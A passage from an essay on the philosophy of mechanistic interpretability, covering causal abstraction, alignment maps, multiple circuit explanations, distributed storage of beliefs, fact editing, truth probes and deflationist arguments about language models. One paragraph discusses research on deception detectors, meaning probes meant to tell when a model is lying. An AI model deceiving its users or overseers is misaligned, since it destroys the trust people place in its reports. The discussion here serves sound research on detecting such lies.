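The network's training data also matters. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, recall a finding by Vafa and others that an Othello network trained on championship games would predict a move after one sequence but reject it after another that led to the same board. The network trained on random games did not do this. In that network, Cao and colleagues found that probes could separate legal moves from illegal ones and distinguish three ways of breaking the rules: using an occupied square, trapping no opposing pieces, and moving out of turn. They left the question of whether the network uses this information to later work.

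### Swapping states between runs

Editing a board is one case of a more general test, in which one intervenes on a system and checks whether the effects are those that an algorithm predicts. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) use this test to say what it means for a physical system to carry out an algorithm. They start from an interventionist view of causation like Woodward's.

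Call the network L and the algorithm H. One needs a translation τ from states of the network to states of the algorithm, and a matching translation ω from interventions on the network to interventions on the algorithm. The two fit if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

One can intervene on the network, run it and translate the result into the algorithm's terms, or translate the intervention first and then run the algorithm with it. If the two results always agree, the algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network. A stricter version, *constructive* abstraction, also requires each variable in the algorithm to have a separate group of units in the network.

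Suppose a network correctly adds three numbers, a + b + c, and we think it first computes a + b and then adds c. If so, some group of activations should hold a + b. To test this, we run the network on (4, 5, 6) and record those activations, which should stand for 9. We then run it on (1, 2, 3) and, partway through, replace the same activations with the recorded ones. Without this change, the network would output 6. If the hypothesis is right, it should now output 9 + 3 = 12.

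An output of 12 is not enough to show that the activations hold a + b, because the output would be the same if they held b + c or a + c. In the first case, the swap would insert 11 and the network would add 1. In the second, it would insert 10 and the network would add 2. Activations from a run on (4, 7, 20) would distinguish the three possibilities, since the output should then be 14 if they hold a + b, 26 if they hold a + c and 28 if they hold b + c.

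Researchers repeat such swaps with many pairs of inputs and measure how often the network's output matches what the algorithm would produce under the same swap. They call this proportion the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

Sometimes the translation is easy to see in the weights. Geiger and colleagues describe a small network that takes four inputs, x₁ to x₄, each 0 or 1. Its task is to compute whether the equalities x₁ = x₂ and x₃ = x₄ are both true or both false. Two of its units output max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁). If x₁ = x₂, both units output 0, and if not, one of them outputs a positive number and the other outputs 0, so their activations are the same if and only if x₁ = x₂.

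In larger networks, a quantity is usually spread over many units that also carry other information. Researchers therefore use a reversible function, called an *alignment map*, to turn the activations into a new list of numbers. They swap some of those numbers and convert the list back into activations. They usually train the map to maximize the accuracy rather than choosing it by hand, which causes problems.

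### When any algorithm fits any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that performs the task, if the alignment map can be arbitrarily complicated. The proof assumes that the possible inputs are countable, that no layer loses information about the input, that every layer can still lead to any output, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order. The first assumption holds for text, and Sutter and colleagues argue that the others are roughly true of real language models.

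The result holds because, if no layer loses information, a complicated enough map can recover the input from the activations, run the algorithm itself, and write back activations that make the network give the algorithm's answer. Philosophers had met the same problem in arguments that almost any physical object carries out almost any computation under a loose enough translation. The map supplies the algorithm, just as a code book for reading chess into the clouds would supply the chess.

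Sutter and colleagues also showed that computers can find such maps in practice. They trained a small network on a version of the task about equal pairs. As in earlier work, accuracy with linear maps fell sharply in the third layer, which seemed to show where the network had finished using the intermediate answers. With nonlinear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer. It was over 80 per cent even in an untrained network with random weights.

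They then turned to language models with between 31 million and 410 million weights. The models had to complete sentences in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to somebody. The right answer is Juana. The proposed algorithm first works out the order in which the two names recur, then picks the other name. Nonlinear maps aligned this algorithm with untrained models of every size with 100 per cent accuracy. Untrained models can't do the task, so they can't be using the algorithm to do it, and the perfect score must come from the maps.

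The obvious reply is to allow only linear maps, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify the intuition behind it. In the largest model, a linear map's accuracy stayed low early in training and rose roughly as the model learned the task, as one would expect if the map were detecting something the model had learned. But the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model itself did on the task. There is also growing evidence that networks store some information nonlinearly, and linear maps would miss it. This leaves Sutter and colleagues with a dilemma, because they know of no principled way to decide how complicated a map may be.

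Linear maps can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some of them can connect causally unrelated features and so imitate a variable the researcher was looking for. In one test, such a map made it look as if the gender of a sentence's subject controlled whether the verb was singular or plural. More restricted maps avoid this but fail on harder tasks.

A better reply may be to test the map on cases unlike those it was trained on. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another, its accuracy was low. A map that has to be learned again for each name is like a code book that needs a new entry for every move. Geiger and colleagues also think generalisation and prediction are the best way to decide which maps to allow. This doesn't give a rule for how complicated a map may be, but it rules out the most spurious maps.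 Checking whether the same kind of map works on an untrained network does too.

The Othello experiments do fairly well on this point. Nanda and colleagues used one fixed direction for each square and state, and Li and colleagues tested their edits on boards that could not occur in a real game. Translations that simple seem unlikely to be playing Othello by themselves.

### Too many explanations

Even if researchers agree on which maps to allow, they may find several explanations that pass. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, chose networks small enough to check almost every possibility. One had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. XOR can be computed in several ways. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether only the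 first input is 1 or only the second is.

They first looked for *circuits*, parts of the network that give the right answers even when the rest is removed, and found 85 that worked perfectly. On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations in terms of logical steps such as AND and OR. They then took two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that matched them under interventions. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

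As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the typical number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had only one. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but not to one. In a larger network that classified handwritten digits as zeros or ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

Some of these explanations may be compatible. If two parts of a network can each compute XOR on their own, perhaps the network computes it twice and both circuits are real. But duplication can't explain why a single circuit has hundreds of interpretations. Suppose a unit's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 1 when both are. The unit appears to compute OR if any activation above 0.25 counts as "yes", and AND if the threshold is 0.75. A better description is that the unit counts how many inputs are 1,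 which explains why both of the others fit. Those two passed because the researcher had allowed only yes-or-no descriptions.

Related problems appear in more realistic work. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports that circuits found in the same model can overlap very little from one data sample to another. Many circuits may be equally good, but random error could also explain the difference. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices that a careful analyst could defend either way, and got circuits that were not functionally interchangeable.

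Having more than one explanation of a network may not matter. Méloux and colleagues point out that classical mechanics has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, that describe the world differently but make identical predictions. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network may be happy with any explanation that lets them do so. But explanations that agree on all the inputs tested so far can still disagree on new ones, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns. When they do, researchers can look for an input that separates them, as the input (4, 7, 20) separated a + b from b + c.

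Preferring the simplest explanation helps, but Méloux and colleagues doubt that it is enough. They question whether one extra unit is reason enough to reject a completely different account of a network. In their experiments, several explanations were often equally simple. They suggest also requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network that it leaves out, and to pass several kinds of test.

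### What makes an explanation faithful?

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) proposes a stricter test than matching outputs. An explanation is *behaviourally* faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is *explanatorily* faithful to the extent that its steps also match the network's activations, layer by layer. For example, "it adds the digits and carries" is behaviourally faithful to a lookup table of small sums, but no step in looking up an answer corresponds to carrying a digit.

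The philosopher Jacqueline Harding gives three conditions for saying that activations represent something. The activations must carry information about it, the network must use that information, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent it. The Othello network meets all three. Probes can read the board from its activations, editing those activations changes the moves it predicts, and the edited network predicts moves for a position other than the one in the actual game. In the network that adds only the first two numbers it is given, the third number fails the second condition because the network doesn't use it.

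Matching steps to activations still requires a translation, so the dilemma about alignment maps arises again. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi also hold that a good explanation compresses what it explains in a way that helps people understand it. This suggests counting the translation as part of the explanation. A map that runs the whole algorithm itself makes the explanation longer, and the network then does almost none of the computation. Dennett likewise included the list of errors when he measured the length of a description.

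Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that every network has one ideal explanation, which researchers try to approach. The results of Méloux and colleagues don't refute this, since there could be a single best explanation that current tests don't identify. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation for a given person depends on the concepts that person already has and how much precision they need. Somebody who wants to steer a network roughly can ignore details that would matter to somebody who has to guarantee that it is safe. For example, the description "it tracks the board" may be precise enough to predict a network's next move in Othello but too crude to predict what the network will learn next.

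All of this assumes that networks that generalise do so using algorithms humans can understand, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. They present it as a conjecture, and think mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if it is true. If it is false of some network, a description such as "it adds" might still predict most of what the network does, but nobody could say which steps inside the network made the description true.

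## Does a neural network hold separate beliefs?

When people explain what somebody did, they assume that he has many beliefs and that one of them can have an effect while the others have none. Ramsey and colleagues illustrate this with the film detective Inspector Clouseau. The butler says he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau knows that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs, and he concludes that the butler is lying. He may have reasoned from his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both. We assume that one of these is what happened, though it may be hard to find out which.

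Under this assumption, which Ramsey and colleagues call *propositional modularity*, beliefs are separate states that have meanings, and each can cause other beliefs and actions. Because they are separate, someone can gain or lose just one. For example, Henry may wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator.

Most psychologists' models of memory used to represent beliefs separately. In a design that Allan Collins and Ross Quillian used in 1972, each remembered proposition has its own node in a diagram, with links to concepts such as "cat" and "paws". Deleting the node for "cats have paws" removes that memory without changing the others. When the model searches its memory to answer a question, a researcher can see which nodes become active.

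### Networks A and B

In 1990 Ramsey and colleagues described a neural network, Network A, that stores the same sort of information without any such parts. It classified sixteen propositions about dogs, cats and fish, ten of them true ("dogs have fur") and six false ("fish have legs"). Each proposition was encoded as a string of sixteen ones and zeros, eight for the animal and eight for the property, with one input unit for each digit. The input units fed four hidden units, which fed a single output unit. Training continued until the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one.

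A network of this size has 68 weights and five constants, and every answer depends on all four hidden units. The codes for "dogs have fur" and "dogs have paws" each contain eight ones and share six of them, so most of the weights that produce one answer also help produce the other. This overlap helped Network A correctly accept "cats have legs" and reject "cats have scales", though neither was in its training set.

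Ramsey and colleagues then trained Network B on the same sixteen propositions plus a seventeenth, "fish have eggs". B's weights differed from A's in many places, and no part of B represented the new proposition. If networks stored beliefs separately, B might have looked like A with a piece added.

They concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether the stored proposition "dogs have fur" played a part in one of the network's answers, whereas we can ask whether Clouseau used what he knew about the hotel. They also pointed out that countless other networks could store "dogs have fur", each with different weights and nothing in common that a theory of networks could describe. Fodor, who had used a similar argument to defend psychology against reduction to physics, suggested putting this second point that way.

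The conclusion Ramsey and colleagues drew, that there are no beliefs, holds only if networks of this kind turn out to be the best account of human belief and memory. The networks must also be rivals to other psychological theories, not just accounts of how the brain carries out the processes those theories describe. Ramsey and colleagues did not argue that human memory works like this. They remarked that someone who finds it absurd to deny that beliefs exist could use the same conditional as an argument against such networks.

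Ramsey, Stich and Garon considered several ways to find beliefs in Network A. Perhaps the belief that dogs have fur is the pattern of activation in the network's four hidden units when it receives "dogs have fur". But a network has only one pattern of activation at a time, and beliefs last. You have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, though you hadn't thought about it today. A *disposition* to produce the pattern does last, but all of Network A's dispositions depend on the same weights, so nobody can say that one of them helped produce an output while another did not.

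Ramsey and colleagues conceded that a network might store separate beliefs in a hidden code, and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument. A word processor, for example, can delete one sentence and no other, even when the parts of that sentence are scattered across the computer's memory and would be hard to find by inspecting it. But they thought critics should give some reason to expect such a code in a network.

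### Does a belief need a part of its own?

Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, objects to the inference that a proposition plays no causal role because no separate part of the network stands for it. A state spread over a whole network can still be a cause, and Ramsey and colleagues gave no argument that it can't.

Her example is the gene for sickle-cell disease, which geneticists treat as a single thing with a distinct effect, even though, she says, the chemical structure behind it is unlikely to matter to biochemical theory. This is an unfortunate choice because biochemists had traced the disease to one changed amino acid in the 1950s. Money is a better example, because payments have effects and people can make them one at a time, although physics has no category for them.

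Egan also thinks the example of Henry's nap needs qualifying. In her version, Henry has forgotten that he unplugged the phone, so he has also forgotten that nobody can ring him. Even in everyday psychology, then, people tend to gain and lose beliefs in clusters.

Other critics looked for separate states at a higher level of description. The philosopher Andy Clark pointed out that researchers can group a network's activation patterns by similarity, and that networks with quite different weights can have much the same groups. That would give Networks A and B something in common. Egan cites a simple network by Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel in which one can add or delete a single representation even though it is spread across the network, which is a small example of what Ramsey and colleagues had asked their critics for.

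In *The Architectural Nonchalance of Commonsense Psychology*, Bogdan presents defenders of the 1990 argument with a dilemma. Common sense may require only that something in the head makes it true that people have separate beliefs, in which case a distributed network might do as well as anything else. Or it may require sentence-like symbols with parts that the brain rearranges. A network could refute that, but Bogdan sees no evidence that ordinary people are committed to it. He adds that when he watches his own spontaneous thinking, he finds a jumble of half-formed associations. If introspection were evidence about how the mind is built, it would strongly favor networks.

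Egan and Bogdan seem right that common sense has no theory of how the brain stores things. But Clouseau's case still poses a problem. If he reasoned from the hotel and not the train, something in him must have been different from what it would have been if he had reasoned from the train instead. Making him forget about the hotel wouldn't reveal this difference, because he might fall back on the train and still accuse the butler. Interpretability researchers face the same difficulty when a network has backup components. A good test would change one piece of stored information and check that the others stay the same.

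### Changing one fact

In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues tried to locate individual facts in language models from the GPT family. For example, they gave a model a prompt about the Eiffel Tower and added random noise to the tokens naming it, so that the model no longer answered "Paris". They then restored the original activations a few at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. The most effective activations were in the middle layers, at the last token of the name. They could make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome by changing the weights of one such layer.

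The change takes only a little algebra. Let k be the activation pattern that stands for the Eiffel Tower at that point, and let W be the layer's table of weights, so that the layer turns k into Wk. To get a different output v, the researchers replace W with

W + (v − Wk)uᵀ,

where u is a list of numbers chosen so that uᵀk = 1. The pattern k now produces v, while any pattern q for which uᵀq = 0 produces exactly what it did before.

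Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs, and we want to raise both outputs by 1 for the pattern (0.6, 0.8) without affecting the outputs for (0.8, −0.6). We add 0.6 to both weights on the first input and 0.8 to both weights on the second. For (0.6, 0.8), each output rises by 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. For (0.8, −0.6), each output changes by 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. All four weights have changed, but the layer's response has changed for only one of the two patterns.

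So the widespread differences between Networks A and B don't rule out a separate change. The extra proposition may not even be what caused them, since two training runs on the same data usually end with different weights if they start from different random values. In a large model, the patterns for different facts overlap somewhat, so editing one fact can disturb others, but the effect can still be fairly specific.

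Later work made the edits look less like changes of belief. Peter Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that the layer where Meng's tracing method located a fact barely predicted which layer was best to edit. An edit may therefore override a stored fact from elsewhere rather than replace it. Roi Cohen and colleagues found that edited models often missed the consequences of what they had supposedly learned. For example, a model edited to identify a boy as a certain actor's son should also identify him as the brother of the actor's daughter.

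Models can fail in a similar way without any editing. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, mention the "reversal curse", in which a language model handles "A is B" but fails on "B is A". If the model had one belief about A and B, it should be able to use that belief in both directions.

In everyday psychology, a person can have a belief and sometimes fail to use it. Ramsey and colleagues note that a man may have long known that the keys are in the refrigerator and still search the bedroom. But if he never looked in the refrigerator and couldn't say what was in there besides the milk, we would begin to doubt that he knew. The editing results suggest that propositional modularity is partly true of language models. Researchers can change some facts in a model nearly one at a time, but what they change sometimes behaves more like a habit of answering than like a belief.

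### Directions for truth

Other researchers have looked for a sign that a model registers statements as true or false. They train a probe on the model's activations to tell true sentences, such as "China is bigger than the Vatican", from false ones, such as "Russia is smaller than Hungary". If a linear probe succeeds, true and false statements separate along a direction in the space of activations.

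In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell reported early success with a nonlinear probe trained on affirmative sentences. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann then showed that the probe did not generalize to sentences containing "not", as Friedman and Duede (2026) recount in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*. Someone who believes that Paris is in France will reject "Paris is not in France", so the probe had not found a general representation of truth.

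Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler proposed a repair. In their account, truth occupies two directions instead of one. Activations along the general direction depend only on whether a statement is true. Along the other, the sign flips when the sentence is negated. A simplified example with made-up numbers shows how this could mislead a probe:

| Statement | General direction | Direction that flips | Sum |
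|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Paris is in Spain (false) | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| Paris is not in Spain (true) | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | −1 | 2 | 1 |

Training a probe only on affirmative sentences doesn't favor either direction over the other. If the probe adds the two numbers and classifies positive totals as true, it gets both affirmative sentences right and both negated ones wrong. A probe trained on all four sentences can learn to use only the general direction. Bürger and colleagues found that this direction also works for new statements on topics that weren't in the probe's training data.

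Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that sufficiently large models separate true from false statements linearly. Interventions could make a model treat a true statement as false or the reverse, which shows that the models use this information.

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) describe one way that learning to predict text could lead a model to represent truth. They trained a very small language model on text in which true statements tended to appear together, as did false ones. The model memorised individual facts within a few steps of training. Much later it learned to separate true statements from false ones, which helped it predict what came next. They found signs of the same pattern in ordinary language models. Similarly, a reader who notices a mistake in a newspaper will expect more mistakes, but he can only notice the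 first if he already knows the relevant fact.

However, *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, a 2026 paper, reports that probes for this direction generalise much less well when judging a statement takes a few more steps of computation. It also describes work from 2025 in which probes worked well on sentences with simple logical changes but less well on exam and quiz questions. In another 2025 result, adding a premise before a statement could change how the probe classified it.

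*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) compares a single direction in small models with a linear probe that can use all the activations. The more facts a model could not produce itself, the further the single direction fell behind the probe. This is roughly what one would expect if the direction reflects knowledge. For the facts a model could not produce, the full probe may be picking up something else, such as how plausible a statement sounds.

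A perfect truth direction would show that a network distinguishes true statements from false ones, but the network could do this whether it stored its facts separately or all together. Finding such a direction would therefore not answer the question that Ramsey and colleagues asked. Network A had one, because its output unit added up the four hidden activations with fixed weights, and the total was high for every true proposition and low for every false one.

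### Two ways of knowing about bananas

In January 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that Anthropic's language model Claude uses one mechanism for the fact that bananas are yellow and another to confirm that the statement "Bananas are yellow" is true. According to The Decoder's *AI models don't have a unified "self"*, a short account of that article, the two mechanisms are not connected. Josh Batson, a researcher at Anthropic, compared a model that contradicts itself to a book where pizza is the best food on one page and pasta is the best on another, since nobody asks what such a book really thinks.

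Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, describe how this kind of checking works in an earlier model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked the model to answer yes or no to the claim that a banana is yellow. The checking was done by *attention heads*, components that carry information from one token to another. Some of these heads responded when the colour suited the fruit, and others when it did not. The researchers had expected the model to work out the colour of a banana and then compare it with "yellow", but they found no clear evidence that it did.

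To test this, the researchers weakened an internal feature for "yellow" in the input to these heads and strengthened one for "red", and the answer changed from yes to no. The same heads helped check sums. Given "18 + 5 = 23", the model seemed to use features for numbers five apart to test whether 5 was the right number to add, again with no clear sign that it had first calculated the total.

If Claude had a single stored belief that bananas are yellow, one might expect it to contribute to both the answer "yellow" and the answer "yes". These findings count against that, but they come from a few prompts, and finding no clear evidence of a link does not show that there is none.

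People also have more than one route to an answer. Kamath and colleagues point out that anyone can reject 24 × 4 = 1,023,331 without multiplying. Many of us fail to recall an actor's name but recognise it at once when somebody says it, and we still say we knew it. It is natural to speak of one belief because the routes usually agree, and people try to resolve the conflict when they don't. Batson's comparison to a book fits a model that contradicts itself in two separate conversations. Within one conversation, however, a model can read its earlier answer and revise it, which a book can't do.

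### What would make a state a belief?

*Are language models rational?* (2024) calls the following argument too simple: language models know that Paris is the capital of France, and whoever knows something believes it, so language models have beliefs. A mind can represent Paris in many ways, and imagining it without the Eiffel Tower is not a mistake, but a belief is faulty if it is false. So even if a model's activations represent the world, something further has to make them beliefs.

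Herrmann and Levinstein set out four conditions for this in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024):

- *Accuracy*: the representation is mostly true where we would expect the system to know the answer.
- *Coherence*: the things it represents as true fit together, so that it doesn't accept both a statement and its negation.
- *Uniformity*: the system represents truth in the same way across different subjects.
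- *Use*: the representation helps to produce what the system does.

Coherence and uniformity come in degrees, and no single condition is enough. For example, many patterns in a network's activations could be roughly coherent by chance, so researchers also need the accuracy and use conditions to narrow them down. Uniformity matters in practice because it would let researchers train a probe on geography and use it to read a model's beliefs about medicine.

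On present evidence, large models do well on accuracy for simple facts. The work on negation strengthened the case for coherence, but the reversal curse and the failures after editing weaken it. Uniformity holds across many topics but less well as questions get harder. As for use, Kamath and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for "correct answer". Suppressing these features on the right option in a multiple-choice question and adding them to a wrong one could shift the model's choice. However, Friedman and Duede report that Goldstein and Levinstein still consider the evidence on use unclear.

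None of the four conditions requires a separate part for each belief, so a network that stores all its facts together, as Network A did, could still meet them. Herrmann and Levinstein's standard is therefore closer to Egan's view of belief than to the view that Ramsey and colleagues attacked. A language model could meet the standard even if the 1990 description of distributed storage were entirely correct.

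The philosopher David Chalmers calls this kind of research *propositional interpretability*. His ambitious goal for it is a "thought logger" that records what an AI system believes, wants and considers probable as it works. The log would need whole propositions, not just a feature for "banana", and the system's attitude to each, because thinking of a bomb in the luggage is very different from believing that there is one. The system would not need to store each proposition separately, so long as a reliable method could read off its attitude to any given proposition.

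Goldstein and Levinstein make the most systematic case that language models meet at least half of what belief requires. They go through the main philosophical theories of what makes an internal state represent something, and argue that language models satisfy a key condition from each, such as that the state carries information, affects behaviour, or has a structure that mirrors what it represents. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark read the locations of cities and the dates of events from the activations of Llama-2, which was trained only on text. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave GPT-3 the numerical colour codes for some shades of red, and it could then work out codes for blues.

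But most theories hold that beliefs and desires also dispose their owner to act, and Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious about this. They ask whether a chatbot's output is stable enough for goals to be the best explanation of it. Its play in games suggests the kind of planning that would support this explanation, but they consider the data inconclusive. Their caution is sensible, because their evidence for representation is much stronger than their evidence for minds. Someone who rejects all talk of machine belief could accept most of the evidence for representation.

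### Believing or only accepting

Friedman and Duede think that probes would leave the question open even if they worked perfectly. Their main objection uses the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between believing something and *accepting* it, which means treating it as settled when deciding what to do. A lawyer may accept throughout a trial that her client is innocent, and plan every question on that basis, without believing it.

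The lawyer's acceptance guides what she does, fits with the other things she says in court and covers many subjects. An accepted claim may also often be true. A state in a language model could therefore pass all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's tests and still be only acceptance. Philosophers tell belief and acceptance apart by how they change. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same from one setting to another, while acceptance depends on what is at stake, so the lawyer drops hers when she gets home.

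The labels on which researchers train their probes have a similar problem. Nearly every statement they mark as true is also widely believed by experts, and most sound reasonable. A probe that had learned to detect expert opinion would score almost the same as one that detected truth. Friedman and Duede also consider that belief may be fragmented, so that even a person's beliefs vary with the situation. If so, a probe trained in one setting could miss what the model believes in another. They conclude that researchers should begin with behaviour across many settings and use internal evidence alongside it.

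The problem matters in practice to anyone who wants to catch a model lying. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) point out in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that labelling an answer a lie requires knowing that the model believed something else. They show that some prompts seem to change what a model believes instead of getting it to say something it believes to be false. A model that contradicts an earlier answer after such a prompt may be sincere both times. Smith and colleagues think there may be no fact about what current models believe in some of these cases.

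These are good reasons not to equate a truth direction with belief, but the objection about acceptance mainly concerns which examples researchers have used. They could give a model the same evidence about whether a bridge is safe and vary only the harm an error would cause, from a late parcel to the deaths of a busload of passengers. They could then keep the stakes fixed and add an engineer's report. If the probe's reading changed with the report but not with the stakes, it would be behaving like belief, and if it changed with the stakes, more like acceptance. Friedman and Duede warn that designing a suitable set of examples would be a research project in itself. A 2025 result showed that an added premise can shift a probe's verdict, but this doesn't settle the matter, because a premise can be new evidence or just something to suppose for the sake of argument.

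## Does "it only predicts the next word" rule out thought?

Many critics think it is a mistake to look for beliefs inside a language model. Engineers trained the model to predict the next token, and it does this by multiplying and adding numbers, so the critics see nothing left for thoughts to explain. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) uses *deflationists* for people who reject every ascription of mental states to language models, and *inflationists* for people who accept at least some.

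### Words with nobody behind them

One well-known deflationist argument comes from linguistics. In *Climbing towards NLU* (short for natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) argue that a system trained only on the form of language cannot, even in principle, learn its meaning. They define form as the marks or sounds themselves, and meaning as the relation between a form and what somebody intends to communicate with it.

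Bender and Koller imagine a very clever octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two castaways on separate islands. It learns which signals tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and answers one castaway in the other's place. It manages small talk well enough. But when the castaway faces an angry bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has never connected the words "bear" and "stick" with actual bears and sticks.

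Good conversation alone doesn't refute Bender and Koller. Today's chatbots give sensible advice about bears, but Bender and Koller could answer that people have written a great deal about bears, and that a good enough predictor can pass on advice without understanding it.

A year later, Bender, Gebru and colleagues added in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* that a model produces text without any intention to communicate or any representation of the reader's state of mind, because its training never involved sharing thoughts with a listener. They described the model as a "stochastic parrot" that stitches together linguistic forms it has seen, according to how likely they are to combine. Readers supply the meaning out of habit, because until recently a person had nearly always written any fluent text they read.

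In slides for a talk, Bender (2024) accepts that some programs could have a communicative intent. A simple flight-booking program, for example, asks for a date in order to fill in part of a request. For ELIZA, a chatbot from 1966, the only intent she can suggest is to produce engaging, on-topic text, and she considers that too remote from what the sentences mean.

Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, is more cautious. In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), he sees no harm in saying that a phone "thinks" it is in the car park, since nobody then tries to reason with the phone. With chatbots, people can forget that they are using shorthand. When a model says that the country south of Rwanda is Burundi, it has found a likely continuation of some text, and Shanahan points out that knowing which word is likely to come next is not the same as knowing where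 Burundi is. He doesn't rule out that some system built on a language model could have beliefs, but he recommends that people keep reminding themselves how the models work.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words mean something on a given occasion only if whoever produces them has the right intentions, and that language models can't have those intentions.

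To support the first premise, they imagine that Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window", thinking it is the animal, when everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. Most of us would say that her statement is false, although her listeners could easily interpret it in a way that makes it true. So what she said depends on which kind of bat she had in mind.

They give several reasons for the second premise. Software cuts text into tokens without regard to meaning, so "bat" gets the same code in both senses. The model then learns to predict tokens from start to finish, so if it has any beliefs, they are about which tokens go together. When somebody asks Sita how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, she remembers where the F train goes, whereas the model has only stored information about sequences of tokens.

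Hattiangadi and Schoubye say readers give the output an *ersatz meaning* by pretending a competent speaker wrote it. This pretence can be useful. If we ask which mammals can fly and the model outputs "a bat", we assume "bat" refers to the animal because that answers our question, and we learn something true.

The point about "bat" having one code is weaker than it looks. Millière and Buckner explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026) that the network takes account of the surrounding words before it predicts anything, so the two senses can end up with different activations. The argument then depends mostly on its remaining claim, that a system trained to predict tokens could have beliefs only about tokens.

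Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, offer a case that is hard to fit with this claim. A language model can draw a picture out of typed characters and make up a name for one part of it. Because the name is new, the model can't have copied what it refers to from earlier uses. They think the model's later uses of the name are easiest to explain if it intended the name for that part. A deflationist could say that the model has only learned the pattern people follow when they name things, and the ease of Lederman and Mahowald's explanation isn't enough to rule this out.

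Whether a model's outputs mean anything is also a different question from whether it thinks. Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that a photocopy of *Silent Spring* is meaningful because it preserves what Rachel Carson intended, but nobody infers from this that the copier thinks. Some philosophers think that a model's words similarly get their meaning from human writers. If they are right, the outputs mean something whether or not the model thinks.

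### From "predicts" to "only predicts"

In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) use the term *redescription fallacy* for arguing that a system can't have some ability because we can describe its workings in simpler, less impressive terms, such as statistics or next-token prediction. They illustrate it with the silly conclusion that a piano can't produce harmony because it is a set of hammers that strike strings.

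A 2026 survey traces the "it only predicts the next word" fallacy to two mistakes. One is forgetting that companies train a model further after it has learned to predict text, for example to give answers that people rate as helpful and honest. The other is confusing the goal that shaped a system with a full description of what the system does. Natural selection favoured brains that helped animals leave offspring, but "it leaves offspring" doesn't explain how a brain works.

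Millière and Buckner accept that such an argument can be valid if there is evidence that a system of the kind described can't have the ability. Computer scientists have found some evidence of this kind by proving, under certain assumptions, limits on what the usual design of language model can compute while it produces a single token. Some problems that need many steps in sequence are beyond those limits. But a model that writes out its intermediate steps can solve more of these problems, so even a proof about the design may be a poor guide to what people can do with the model.

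"Next-token predictor" is already a fairly high-level description of a model, since deflationists could have said that it only multiplies numbers. In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Downes, Forber and Grzankowski (2024) think we are right to describe the model as more than a "number cruncher", because training rewards it for its tokens. They argue that similar reasons justify still higher-level descriptions. A deflationist who stops at tokens therefore has to explain why we should not go further.

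Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, call their opponent the "just an X" sceptic. Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but it doesn't follow that he is just a basketball player. A hundred-dollar bill is dyed cotton and linen, but it is also worth a hundred dollars. Cappelen and Dever think the word "just" is mainly rhetorical, and that people find it persuasive when applied to language models because we are less sure what else the models might be.

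They also consider a sceptic who adds the premise that text prediction fully explains everything a model does. They reply that nobody knows how to give such an explanation, and they also pose a dilemma. If "everything a model does" includes understanding questions, the sceptic has admitted that models understand. If it doesn't, the sceptic has assumed the conclusion.

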